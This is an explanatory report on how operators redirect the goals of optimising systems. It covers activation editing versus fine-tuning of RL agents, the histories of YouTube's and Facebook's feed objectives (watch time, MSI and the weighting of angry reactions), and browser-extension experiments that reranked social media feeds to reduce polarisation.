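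Other work aims to make the approach simpler and more widely usable. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) found that learning to predict the next state gives competitive features, provided an extra constraint keeps them distinct. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the standard set-up assumes an agent can observe the full state of its world, and studies agents that see only part of it.

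### What retraining costs

An operator whose agent has no adjustable reward weights can always train it further on a new reward, a process called *fine-tuning*. This takes little computing for a small game. Each of Langosco and colleagues' full training runs took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. But fine-tuning requires a reward for the new goal and somewhere safe for the agent to make mistakes. Engineers also have to recheck the agent's old skills afterward, because fine-tuning can alter every weight in the network.

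Training a game-playing agent on a new goal can erase skills it learned earlier, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. The same weights support many skills, so changes that improve one can damage another.

In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026) measured this in a simulation of eight small drones. The drones could already fly to their destinations without hitting anything. The new goal was to fly there in two square formations of four.

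The researchers compared fine-tuning with their own method, which leaves the original network unchanged and edits its activations. They first translate one layer's activations into a larger set of features, most of which are zero at any moment, and find the features that vary with the behaviour they want to change. A small second network then learns by trial and error how much to scale and shift those features at each moment of the flight. Both methods used the same amount of simulated experience and the same reward, which still penalised crashes and distance from the destination.

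| Policy | Average error in distances between drones | Flights without a collision | Drones that arrived safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 20% | 93.5% | 89.0% |
| Trained from scratch | 472% | 0% | 0% |
| Edited activations | 9% | 98.5% | 99.4% |

Fine-tuning made the formations somewhat better, but the share of drones that failed to arrive safely rose from 0.3% to 11%. Results were good at first and got worse as training went on, so stopping earlier might have given a better result. The comparison covers only one task and comes from the paper that introduced the rival method.

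Fine-tuning doesn't always do this much damage. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, trained an agent to reach a goal by either of two routes, then tried to make it prefer the upper one. Fine-tuning raised the share of trips by that route from 43% to 86% and made trips only slightly longer. This task is much simpler than flying eight drones around obstacles.

### Steering drones, football teams and robot arms

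Das and colleagues also gave their drones a goal unrelated to the original training. They put three surveillance cameras in each simulated room and rewarded the drones for staying out of view. The drones came into a camera's view 68% less often. The share of flights without a collision fell from 99.1% to 96.5%, and the share of drones that arrived safely fell from 92.4% to 91.2%. In a room with dense camera coverage, some drones avoided the cameras altogether but stopped short of their destinations.

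This goes further than moving the cheese, because the original network had no information about cameras. The second network received that information and used the first one's ability to swerve and change speed. So an edit can add a goal the original designers never considered, as long as engineers supply the missing information and a reward for using it. The method involves training the second network without retraining the original.

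Simpler edits often fail. A common method subtracts the average activations in bad examples from those in good ones and adds the difference to the network's activations. Poupart and colleagues show why this didn't work in their two-route test. At the fork, the agent sees the same thing whichever way it is about to go, so its activations are the same and the difference is zero. The routes produce different activations only after the agent has chosen. Mini and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing pictures with and without cheese, which differ from the start.

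Poupart and colleagues instead calculate how the activations would have to change to make each action more likely. They weight these changes by how well the action turned out, then average them into one edit. This edit raised use of the upper route to 82%, compared with at most 49% for the three older methods they tested.

They also tried the method on simulated football teams. For one team that rarely passed, an edit raised completed passes from 6 to about 30 a match. The team's average goal difference fell from +0.2 to −0.4, but results varied too much between matches to show that the edit caused the drop. For a team that already passed often, an edit meant to encourage passing reduced completed passes from 70 to 28, so an operator who measured only the first team would have badly overestimated the method.

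Researchers have begun to use similar edits on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, changed the behaviour of two such models, one in simulation and one on a real robot arm, without fine-tuning them. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that a simple controller could improve the steered behaviour, such as the height or speed of a movement, but did not fully preserve the robot's ability to finish its task. The paper therefore trains a separate controller for each task and rewards it for both the steered behaviour and task completion.

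*RoboIRS* (2026) uses edits to make a robot succeed more often at its existing tasks, a more modest aim than giving it a new goal. Its simulated tests covered 15 tasks that the robot already completed about 10% to 85% of the time. The researchers left out changes to the instructions or to the look of objects, because with those changes the robot nearly always failed or nearly always succeeded.

The methods work outside simulation, but so far only on a narrow range of goals. Das and colleagues ran the formation task on real palm-sized drones, with all the computing on board, but tested the camera task only in simulation. They do not formally guarantee that an edited policy is safe. The humanoid's new rewards concerned posture and movement. None of these experiments involved redirecting a commercial product or having a robot protect bystanders.

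Editing activations also requires access to the network's design and weights. Companies usually keep these private, so in practice only the operator can redirect an agent this way.

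## How YouTube and Facebook changed what their feeds maximise

YouTube and Facebook can change what their feeds maximise without anyone else's permission, because each company controls its own models, weights and data. Both have done so more than once. Both also turned to surveys, because clicks and comments don't show whether people were glad they saw something. YouTube trained a model to predict the survey answers. Facebook used surveys to help decide how many points likes, comments and shares were worth, and its own researchers later found signs that this scoring rewarded anger.

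### From clicks to watch time to satisfaction

In 2008 YouTube ranked videos by popularity, on one "Trending" page for everybody. It later used clicks to judge what each viewer wanted, but by 2011 it had noticed that people also clicked on videos that weren't what they wanted, as YouTube explains in *On YouTube's recommendation system*. Someone looking for footage of a Wimbledon match could click on several videos of fans talking about it, and every click counted in favour of those videos.

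Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive, sent YouTube's leaders an email headed "Watch time, and only watch time". *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) quotes his reasoning that viewers are happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than the whole of a one-minute one. YouTube added watch time to its recommendations in 2012. Views, the old measure, immediately fell by 20%, but the company kept the change.

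Watch time is still a proxy, and people regret some of the hours they spend watching. YouTube gives the example of staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. In 2015 it began using surveys that ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. YouTube counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". If someone watches an hour of videos they would give two stars and 20 minutes of videos they would give five, their watch time is 80 minutes and their valued watchtime is 20.

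Most viewers don't rate most videos, so YouTube trained a model to predict the rating each viewer would give. The company keeps some real ratings out of the training data and uses them to check the predictions. Obermeyer's team made a similar change to the hospital score when it replaced cost with illness as the label, but a hospital already has records of illness, while YouTube has to ask people for their ratings.

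### How engagement and satisfaction become one ranking

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that chooses what YouTube offers after the current video. Several algorithms first pick a few hundred candidates, such as videos on the same topic or videos that people often watch together with the current one. A neural network then predicts the viewer's engagement with each candidate (such as whether they will click and how long they will watch) and their satisfaction (such as whether they will like or dismiss the video and how they would rate it).

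A formula multiplies the predictions together, giving each its own weight, and the product decides the order. Engineers set the weights by hand, looking for good results on both engagement and satisfaction. In a simple formula of this type, each weight is a power:

score = (predicted minutes)ᵃ × (predicted stars)ᵇ

Suppose the network predicts that a viewer will watch video A for 10 minutes and give it 2.5 stars, and watch video B for 6 minutes and give it 4.5 stars. If a is 1 and b is 0, only minutes count and A wins by 10 to 6. If b is also 1, B wins by 27 to 25.

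Making all the predictions with one network is efficient, but training it to predict clicks better can make it worse at predicting ratings. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave the network several smaller parts, called experts, which each prediction uses in different proportions. In a live test against a smaller network without experts, the version with eight experts raised time spent on recommended videos by 0.45% and the survey measure of satisfaction by 3.07%. A network without experts but as large as the eight-expert version raised them by 0.1% and 1.89%.

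Better predictions can thus improve both measures at once. But when people will watch a video for a long time and then wish they hadn't, whether the system recommends it still depends on weights that YouTube's engineers choose.

### Demoting tabloid and borderline videos

In 2015 YouTube noticed sensational, tabloid-style videos on people's homepages and stopped recommending them. Goodrow's example is "World's Worst Parents", whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on a stove. After three weeks the change had reduced watch time by half a percent, but YouTube kept it, and by three months watch time had risen above its earlier level. Goodrow, quoted by Stray, attributes this to people looking for more satisfying videos once the gruesome ones were harder to find. YouTube's blog post reports a gain of 0.5% over two and a half months compared with having no limits, and doesn't mention the early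 loss.

Satisfaction surveys can't deal with every harmful video, because some viewers like harmful videos. YouTube points out that someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but it still doesn't want to recommend them. In 2019 it began demoting what it calls borderline content, which comes close to breaking its rules without doing so. Trained evaluators judge whether videos in a sample are misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful, and a model learns to apply their judgments to the rest. YouTube then demotes borderline videos even when it predicts that the viewer would be satisfied with them.

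In the United States, this led to a 70% drop in the time people spent watching borderline videos that YouTube had recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. The figure excludes viewing of such videos through subscriptions, searches and links. YouTube also decides which videos count as borderline and measures the viewing itself.

### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

In late 2017, people were commenting on, liking and resharing Facebook posts less than before. That December, the company decided to rank posts by a new measure called *meaningful social interactions* (MSI), Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, an article for CNN Business. Metz relied on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had disclosed to US regulators and Congress.

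Facebook gave the public a different reason. Two of its researchers wrote in December 2017 that talking with friends online can be good for people, while scrolling passively may make them feel worse. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that the goal of the company's product teams would change from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more meaningful interactions. More conversation between friends would serve both reasons, unless the conversation was a quarrel.

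Staff had just over a month to choose the weights. They based them partly on their survey of more than 69,000 people in five countries, which asked what kinds of feedback people found meaningful to give and receive. The answers indicated that who was interacting mattered more than how. Staff also based the weights on experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, using the results to predict how many new posts people would write after getting such feedback.

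For the first half of 2018, Facebook gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction (such as "love" or "angry") or a reshare without added text 5, and a reply to an event invitation 15. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30, and a comment could qualify with about five different words. As Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz, the surveys apparently didn't cover the content of posts or comments. An abusive comment could therefore earn the same 30 points as a congratulatory one.

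In the invented example below, post A is a friend's photo of a new flat and post B is a link to an article attacking a political party. The table shows what Facebook's models might predict for every 1,000 people who see each post.

| Action | Points each | Post A: number | Post A: points | Post B: number | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 100 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 10 | 50 | 20 | 100 |
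| Reshare without text | 5 | 5 | 25 | 10 | 50 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 2 | 60 | 12 | 360 |
| **Total** | | **117** | **235** | **72** | **540** |

If every action counted once, post A would score 117 and post B 72. With the leaked point values, post B scores 540 and post A 235, and twelve comments account for two-thirds of post B's total.

Facebook could also multiply the total by a figure for how close the people interacting were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Suppose post A's interactions are between close friends and count in full. If the people arguing under post B are strangers, its total falls to 162, which is lower than post A's. If they are in the same group, it falls only to 270, which is still higher than post A's.

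Facebook made most of the change to its feed after the 5% fall in time spent that Stray links to the new measure. Facebook (2018) reported that changes in the last quarter of 2017, such as showing fewer viral videos, had reduced time on the site by about 50 million hours a day. WGBH (2018) gives the 5% figure and 1.4 billion daily users, so the loss was roughly two minutes per user per day. The points scale launched in January 2018 and, according to an internal note that Metz describes, increased the time people spent looking at their feeds over that year, along with comments, daily users and revenue.

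### What Facebook's researchers found

In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that divisive posts were spreading best and that publishers had a reason to make more of them. His example was a BuzzFeed post about things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). If all the comments were long enough to qualify, they counted for as much as 480,000 likes before any adjustment for closeness. BuzzFeed's posts about self-care and animals did poorly.

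In November 2018, a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same was true for 13 other popular publishers. The researcher wrote that some publishers would respond by maximising profit at the expense of their readers' well-being, and that the financial incentives did "not appear to be aligned with our mission".

By April 2019, political parties in several European countries had told Facebook that the change had made politics worse. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties described being trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning. The parties had an obvious motive to blame an algorithm, but their accounts are hard to dismiss because they were admitting to their own negative campaigning.

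The "angry" reaction got the most attention. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that it was much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news, according to *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). Other research found that people disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts.

The Cato Institute objected that the fivefold weight applied to all the emoji reactions and that people used "love" far more than "angry". This is a fair point about the total effect. A 2020 document that Merrill and Oremus cite lists 63 billion likes, 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million "angry" reactions a week. At five points each, "angry" would have added about 2 billion points a week and "love" 55 billion. But a feed ranks posts against each other, so a small number of angry reactions can still matter if they cluster on the worst posts, as the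 2019 research indicates they did.

### Which fixes Facebook adopted

Merrill and Oremus trace several attempts to change the weights.

| When | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Cut every emoji reaction from 5 likes to 4 | Adopted |
| April 2019 | Demote posts with a disproportionate share of angry reactions | Adopted, effect unknown |
| From July 2019 | Cut several reactions to the value of one like, or to nothing | Not adopted worldwide |
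| Late 2019 | Count "angry" for less, or remove the button | Refused |
| 2020 | Cut every reaction to 1.5 likes | Adopted |
| September 2020 | Cut "angry" to 0, raise "love" and "sad" to 2, ignore one-character comments | Adopted |
| January 2021 | Cap the weight on live video at 60, when it had gone as high as 600 | Adopted after the US Capitol riot |

The 2019 proposals would have been easy to carry out, and one employee noted that they raised fewer policy concerns than trying to detect toxic comments. But senior managers would have had to accept that different emotions could have different values, and another employee later wrote that "the voice of caution won out". Some staff made a reasonable case for caution, pointing out that anger is a basic human emotion and may be essential to protests against corrupt governments. But giving every reaction five points was also a choice about emotions,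 because it promoted posts that made people angry.

Public relations affected the final figure too. According to a July 2020 document quoted by Metz, staff consulted the communications team on whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 for anger would be easier to defend to outsiders.

After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. If that is right, Facebook could have had these benefits earlier with almost no loss of activity. But Facebook changed other weights at around the same time, so this change may not account for all of the improvement. It also left most of the scale in place. In the example above, if all 20 reactions to post B were angry, removing them would cut its total from 540 to 440, still far ahead of post A.

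A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", since the company had already counted likes, comments and shares. She said Facebook based MSI on significant research, ran three tests before launch and continually updated the formula. Another spokesperson, Dani Lever, told Merrill and Oremus that Facebook keeps working to understand which content creates negative experiences so that it can show less of it, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions. In these replies, neither spokesperson disputed the weights or the internal findings.

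### Why one change has unexpected effects

An engineer can change a weight in minutes, but predicting how the change will affect the whole feed is much harder. Stray notes that a large platform may run dozens or hundreds of components, each optimising something. These components depend on one another. YouTube's ranker, for example, can choose only among the candidates that other algorithms pass to it, so raising the weight on satisfaction can't help a video that none of them picked.

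In 2019, Facebook found a more serious dependence between parts of its ranking formula. It usually limited a harmful post by cutting the post's score, for example by half. A typical score was a few hundred, but a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Half of that was still high enough to put a post at the top of anyone's feed. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. The demotion worked as designed, but boosts from other parts of the formula had made it useless for the posts spreading fastest.

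Models also learn from how people responded to feeds that earlier models produced. People tend to click on whatever is at the top, so a new model can overrate a video because of its position and put it at the top again. Zhao and colleagues trained a small extra component to estimate the effect of position, then ignored position when ranking. This raised engagement by 0.24%, but they note that the data contain other biases, some of them unknown. An operator who changes the goal therefore still trains on data that reflect habits people formed under the old one.

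Surveys show what people value more directly than their behaviour does, but platforms have far fewer survey responses than recorded actions. YouTube's systems recorded hundreds of billions of user actions a day in 2019, while Social Media Today reports that the company sends out millions of surveys a month. Even with 10 million surveys a month and only 100 billion actions a day, there would be 300,000 recorded actions for each survey. A model therefore has to predict the missing answers, mostly from the same behavioural data that the surveys were meant to correct for.

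Engineers usually test a change on some users for a limited time, and the results can be misleading. YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos would have looked like a mistake after a three-week test but an improvement after three months. Facebook tested MSI before launch, but learned only in April 2018 that it was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By that September, Facebook had switched 11 countries to a mixture of MSI and recommended video. The same action can also mean different things in different countries. In Myanmar, people took a "haha" reaction to a serious post as an insult, yet it earned as many points as "love".

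A test on a small share of users also can't show how creators will respond. A publisher has little reason to rewrite its headlines for 1% of its readers, but a good reason once the change reaches everyone. The Polish party changed its posts only after the new ranking was in place. Other people gamed the formula more crudely, by commenting "yes" or a full stop. Each such comment counted as much as 15 likes, until Facebook stopped rewarding those with only one character. "Like any optimization, there's going to be some ways that it gets exploited," Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, told Merrill and Oremus. Stray recommends continually monitoring and revising the measures, which resembles the regular reviews in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

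### Targets, revenue and control

Companies set goals for employees as well as for algorithms. While YouTube was trying to reach a billion hours of viewing a day, its engineers looked for changes that might add as little as 0.2% to watch time, and in 2016 they found about 150. If each added only 0.2%, together they would have raised watch time by 35%. The tabloid demotion initially reduced watch time by half a percent, as much as two or three of these changes might add, so a team with a watch-time target had a reason to oppose it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which studies platform design, found that companies often tie employees' performance measures and incentives to engagement.

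Zuckerberg's announcement gave teams a new goal to pursue, as well as a new formula. But Facebook still used growth to test whether the new goal was working. In early 2019, its ranking team concluded that meaningful social interactions (MSI) was "no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions", meaning visits to the app. That was a sensible objection to MSI as a growth tactic, but it didn't show whether people's interactions were meaningful.

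Lower engagement doesn't always reduce revenue. Marketing Dive reports that in the quarter when time on Facebook fell by 5%, revenue rose by 44%, mainly because the average price of an advertisement rose by 43%. YouTube says that borderline videos lose it money because many advertisers avoid them. Over longer periods, the financial incentive to keep engagement high is harder to avoid. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, points out that Meta, Facebook's parent company, has for years warned investors that lower engagement could significantly harm its revenue. Stray argues that business and social goals sometimes coincide but that nobody should count on it.

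When these goals conflict, a few executives decide. Fortune (2021) reported that Zuckerberg held most of Facebook's voting shares and controlled its board. Facebook's researchers could find a harm, propose a new weight and show that it would have few drawbacks, but they couldn't adopt it. Overdorf and colleagues' distinction between design errors and conflicts of interest is hard to apply to Facebook as a whole, because many of its staff treated the angry weight as an error to fix while their managers left it in place for another year or more.

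### Telling the feed what to show

Users have had a little control over their feeds for some time. In 2022, Facebook added "Show more" and "Show less" buttons, which it later renamed "Interested" and "Not interested", according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). Users can express a dislike with these buttons but can't give a reason for it. Someone who taps "Not interested" on a video of a football riot may be tired of football, violence or that channel.

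In October 2026 Meta brought Your Algorithm to Facebook's main feed and its short videos, Reels. Users can write what they want more or less of in ordinary language, and a large language model interprets the request. Recommendations then respond in real time, according to a Meta statement quoted in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* (Sunil, 2026). *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that users can also add or remove topics Facebook has inferred they like, and that the app may show a follow-up question after someone taps one of the older buttons. Instagram had offered a version since December 2025, and Threads, another Meta app, launched one in June 2026.

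This lets users make written requests, which X's ranker, as described earlier, cannot accept. Even with the language model, the operator still has to choose the weights, including how much a request counts when it conflicts with the user's behaviour.

Suppose a user asks for fewer political arguments but keeps commenting on them. In the earlier example, political post B scored 540 points and the friend's photo 235. If the app halved the scores of political posts for this user, post B would still rank above the photo, 270 to 235, and the user might conclude that the request had no effect. The app would have to cut post B's score by at least 57% to put the photo first.

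There are reasons to trust what people do over what they ask for. People ask for documentaries and then enjoy comedies, and a request from last spring may no longer apply. Requests are also vague, since "less politics" may or may not cover a friend's post about a strike. But a comment written in anger isn't good evidence that someone wants another argument. Stray cites research on people addicted to social networks, who have typically tried to cut down and failed. When they ask for a change to their feed, they mean the request to override their behaviour.

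A request that someone has thought about should therefore usually take priority over their clicks, at least until they change it. If their clicks keep conflicting with the request, the app could ask whether they still want it, and Meta's follow-up questions would be a natural way to do so. But an operator with engagement targets has a reason to let new clicks gradually outweigh the request.

A feed that gave users exactly what they asked for would still achieve only part of social alignment. A user could ask for more anti-vaccine posts and enjoy them, while other people may catch diseases as a result. In YouTube's flat-earth example, content that satisfies a viewer can likewise harm others, which is why the company's rule on borderline content overrides satisfaction. Such rules are also risky because they let a company decide what counts as harmful to society.

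Individual choices also can't control what everyone else sees. A Polish voter could remove every political quarrel from their own feed, but parties would still write negative posts as long as enough other voters responded to them. In 2020, Stray thought natural-language controls might let people express more complicated wishes, but expected most users to leave most settings alone. The default feed would then still determine most of what people see. Stray proposed giving the affected communities, including people who don't use the product, a say in what it measures and maximises. Stray found no public record that YouTube or Facebook had consulted these communities about the changes to their feeds.

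## Experiments that gave social media feeds another goal, or none

Researchers outside a social media company can't edit its ranking formula, but they can change what a willing user sees. A browser extension, a small program that the user installs, can intercept the posts sent to a laptop and reorder them before the browser displays them. Researchers can then test a new goal on the real platform, with people's own friends and news, without the company's agreement.

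Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used this method to test five new rankings around the 2024 US presidential election. Their 9,386 participants used Facebook, X or Reddit, and the experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers wanted to know whether a feed could make political opponents dislike each other less without losing its users' attention.

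### How the extension works

When a participant opened one of the three sites, the extension requested the first batch of posts, usually 50, and sent their text to the researchers' server. A program there reordered the posts, removed some or added others, and the extension passed the new list to the page. Facebook delivers only five posts at a time, so the extension handled the first 10 at once and another 35 in the background. Advertisements stayed in place, as did photos and videos without text. Posts further down the feed kept the platform's order.

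The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the five rankings or to a control group of 2,729 people. The control group's posts went through the same server and came back in their original order. The server returned every list after half a second. If the page had loaded more slowly only for people with the new rankings, they might have used the sites less out of impatience, and the researchers would have attributed the drop to the rankings.

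The method works only in the Chrome browser on a computer, so the researchers recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. The feeds on their phones did not change.

### Five rankings and the models that scored posts

A feed needs a measure of compassion to promote compassionate posts. Participants saw 196 million posts and comments during the study, far too many for people to rate, so the researchers used language models instead.

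Two of the rankings relied on Perspective, a tool from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that helped pay for this part of the experiment. Jigsaw had trained a language model on people's ratings of 11,973 online comments, so that it could estimate how strongly a text shows a given attribute. *Uprank Bridging* ordered posts by the average of six attributes: reasoning, personal story, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* started from the same average and subtracted two others:

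score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Here "persuasion" combines fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and us-against-them language. "Toxicity" combines general toxicity with insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity.

Suppose a nurse's account of a hospital closure scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.1 for persuasion and 0.1 for toxicity, while a well-argued but vicious attack on a politician scores 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6. The first ranking puts the attack higher, by 0.7 to 0.6, and the second puts the nurse's account higher, by 0.5 to 0.15. X's ranking score is also a weighted sum, but it weights a viewer's predicted actions rather than the qualities of the post. Both Perspective rankings moved posts by an average of about 30% of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50.

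The other three came from a competition judged by a panel of academics, and they changed which posts people saw as well as the order. *Diverse Approval* used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to estimate, from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find a post. A post passed if the lower of its two ratings was at least 3. One rated 5 for Democrats and 2 for Republicans therefore failed, while one with ratings of 3 and 4 passed, although both average 3.5. The ranking replaced posts about political and social issues with posts that passed.

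*Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the posts. It used the larger GPT-4o to find posts that contradict what people expect of each party. The prompt gave the example of Texas producing more solar energy than California. The model also scored each post for outrage, conspiracy theories, pessimism and several other qualities, and a post had to pass a threshold on each. Team members set the thresholds by reading posts with different scores and deciding which were fit to show.

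*Add News* inserted posts from 95 news outlets that two rating services consider reliable. A quarter of the posts came from left-leaning outlets, a quarter from right-leaning ones and half from the centre. A language model matched the posts to topics in the user's feed. Inserted posts could make up at most 15% of what a user saw in a day.

It is less certain how accurately the models rated posts. In Jigsaw's tests, if one comment showed an attribute and another didn't, Perspective gave the first a higher score 86% to 97% of the time, depending on the attribute. But the researchers dropped the classifier for "nuance", which scored 88%, because it responded mostly to the length of a comment. They also dropped a classifier for profanity because it flagged too many constructive posts. Nobody systematically checked GPT-4o-mini's guesses about what average Republicans and Democrats would like,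 so a poor result for *Diverse Approval* could be due to inaccurate guesses rather than a flaw in the idea.

Choosing the attributes is also a political judgement, because moral outrage is sometimes justified and the classifier doesn't assess whether it is. Stray and colleagues answer that they want to make conflict constructive without removing it or forcing people to agree.

### What the new rankings changed

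The main outcome was *affective polarisation*, or how much more warmly people feel about their own party than about the other. Participants rated voters of each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and said how comfortable they were having friends from each. The gap between the two warmth ratings averaged about 40 points.

The table shows each ranking's effect compared with the control group. The first two columns are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. Negative numbers mean less polarisation in the first column and a worse experience in the second. Bold marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

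| Ranking | Polarisation | Reported experience | Facebook, minutes a day | X, minutes a day | Reddit, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |
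| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
| All five, as reported | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | **−0.37** | **+0.32** | **−0.20** |

Together, the rankings reduced polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap in warmth by 1.5 degrees. That gap has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over the past four decades, so the change offsets about two and a half years of widening. Participants also became slightly more likely to say that most people can be trusted.

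The rankings had no detectable average effect on well-being, empathy with the other party or support for political violence. None of them, not even *Add News*, helped people tell real headlines from altered ones.

People reported slightly worse experiences. The survey asked whether, on each site in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. Most of the decline came from *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that news can be upsetting and that people may dislike posts that contradict their assumptions. They also hadn't tested the rankings on users beforehand.

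The changes in time spent that Stray and colleagues report amount to a loss of about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and a gain of 11% on X. They call these changes small, which is true in minutes. On their computers, however, participants spent only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit. Few managers would consider 7% small, since YouTube's engineers once looked for changes worth 0.2% of watch time.

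The gain in time spent on X is the more surprising result, because it means X's own ranking wasn't already getting as much time from these users as it could. Likes, shares and other recorded actions on X also rose. X may therefore have been able to make its feed less divisive while increasing activity, in which case its ranking wasn't serving even the company's own interests as well as it could.

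### How strong the evidence is

The paper concludes that a feed can improve some social outcomes "without necessarily conflicting with the engagement-driven business model". The fall in polarisation behind this conclusion is very small, at 0.027 standard deviations, which moves a typical participant from the 50th percentile of polarisation to about the 49th. The change in the overall index is significant at the 5% level, but the 1.5-degree change is not. The paper describes participants as warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own, but neither change is individually significant.

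In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's blog post *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team defends the size of the effect. Treatments that people receive once or a few times, such as an advertisement, a quiz or a conversation, narrow the gap by an average of 5.4 degrees, but the effect wears off. A platform can apply a ranking to all its users at once and keep it running. This is a good argument for caring about small effects. But the team also calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding", which the experiment didn't test. The final survey, in January, came roughly three to four months after the rankings started, and the researchers didn't survey people after the rankings ended.

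Averaging the five rankings also obscures how each one performed, and a platform would have to adopt a particular ranking. Only two had a significant effect alone, and the sample was too small to show that those two worked better than the rest. The researchers had registered the averaged analysis in advance, so they didn't choose it for its result, and all five estimates point in the same direction. But they also registered ten main outcomes. If none of the rankings had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one outcome would pass the 5% significance threshold.

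Another problem with the pooled figures for time is that they match, to within about a thousandth of a minute, the figures the paper gives elsewhere for the two Perspective rankings alone. The paper doesn't explain why. A plain average of the five rankings would be about −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. These changes are in the same direction as the reported ones, but the gain on X is less than half as large. The best evidence for the paper's conclusion is therefore the single ranking *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic*, which reduced polarisation and increased time on X by almost half a minute, though even that ranking somewhat reduced use of Facebook and Reddit.

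When the researchers excluded everyone who had used X in the two weeks before the rankings began, the fall in polarisation shrank to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer significant. It was 0.027 again when they excluded only people who had used X for more than five minutes a week. The effect may depend partly on X, but these checks can't show whether it does.

Many people dropped out. The team screened over 250,000 people and spent more than $400,000 on recruitment. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and 3,739 answered the last one. Participants with new rankings were no more likely to skip the later surveys than the control group, so dropout probably didn't create the effect. The result barely changed when the team counted people who kept the extension for two days, or only those who kept it for two weeks. People willing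 to keep such an extension for months may still respond differently from everyone else. Also, 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

The team argues that the desktop-only design understates the true effect, because participants still saw the ordinary rankings on their phones. That is plausible for polarisation but less clear for time spent, because someone who found the new feed dull on a laptop could have switched to a phone, where the extension wouldn't have recorded their use.

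Like any test on a small share of users, the experiment couldn't show how creators would respond. The team expects creators to make the effect larger, because journalists and politicians would write more constructive posts if those did better. People who become less polarised also tend to share less polarising material, which would affect their friends. Both effects are plausible, but creators learn to exploit whatever a feed rewards, as some publishers did on Facebook. For example, a politician could open an attack with a moving personal story, because Perspective counts personal stories in a post's favour. Only a platform that adopted such a ranking for everyone could find out which response is stronger.

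### Similar experiments on X and Bluesky

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) had already used an extension to move X posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up or down the feed. After participants saw less of this material for ten days, their gap in warmth had narrowed by 2.1 degrees, according to Stray and colleagues. In another earlier experiment, the gap narrowed by 0.96 degrees among people who subscribed to news outlets from the other side on Facebook.

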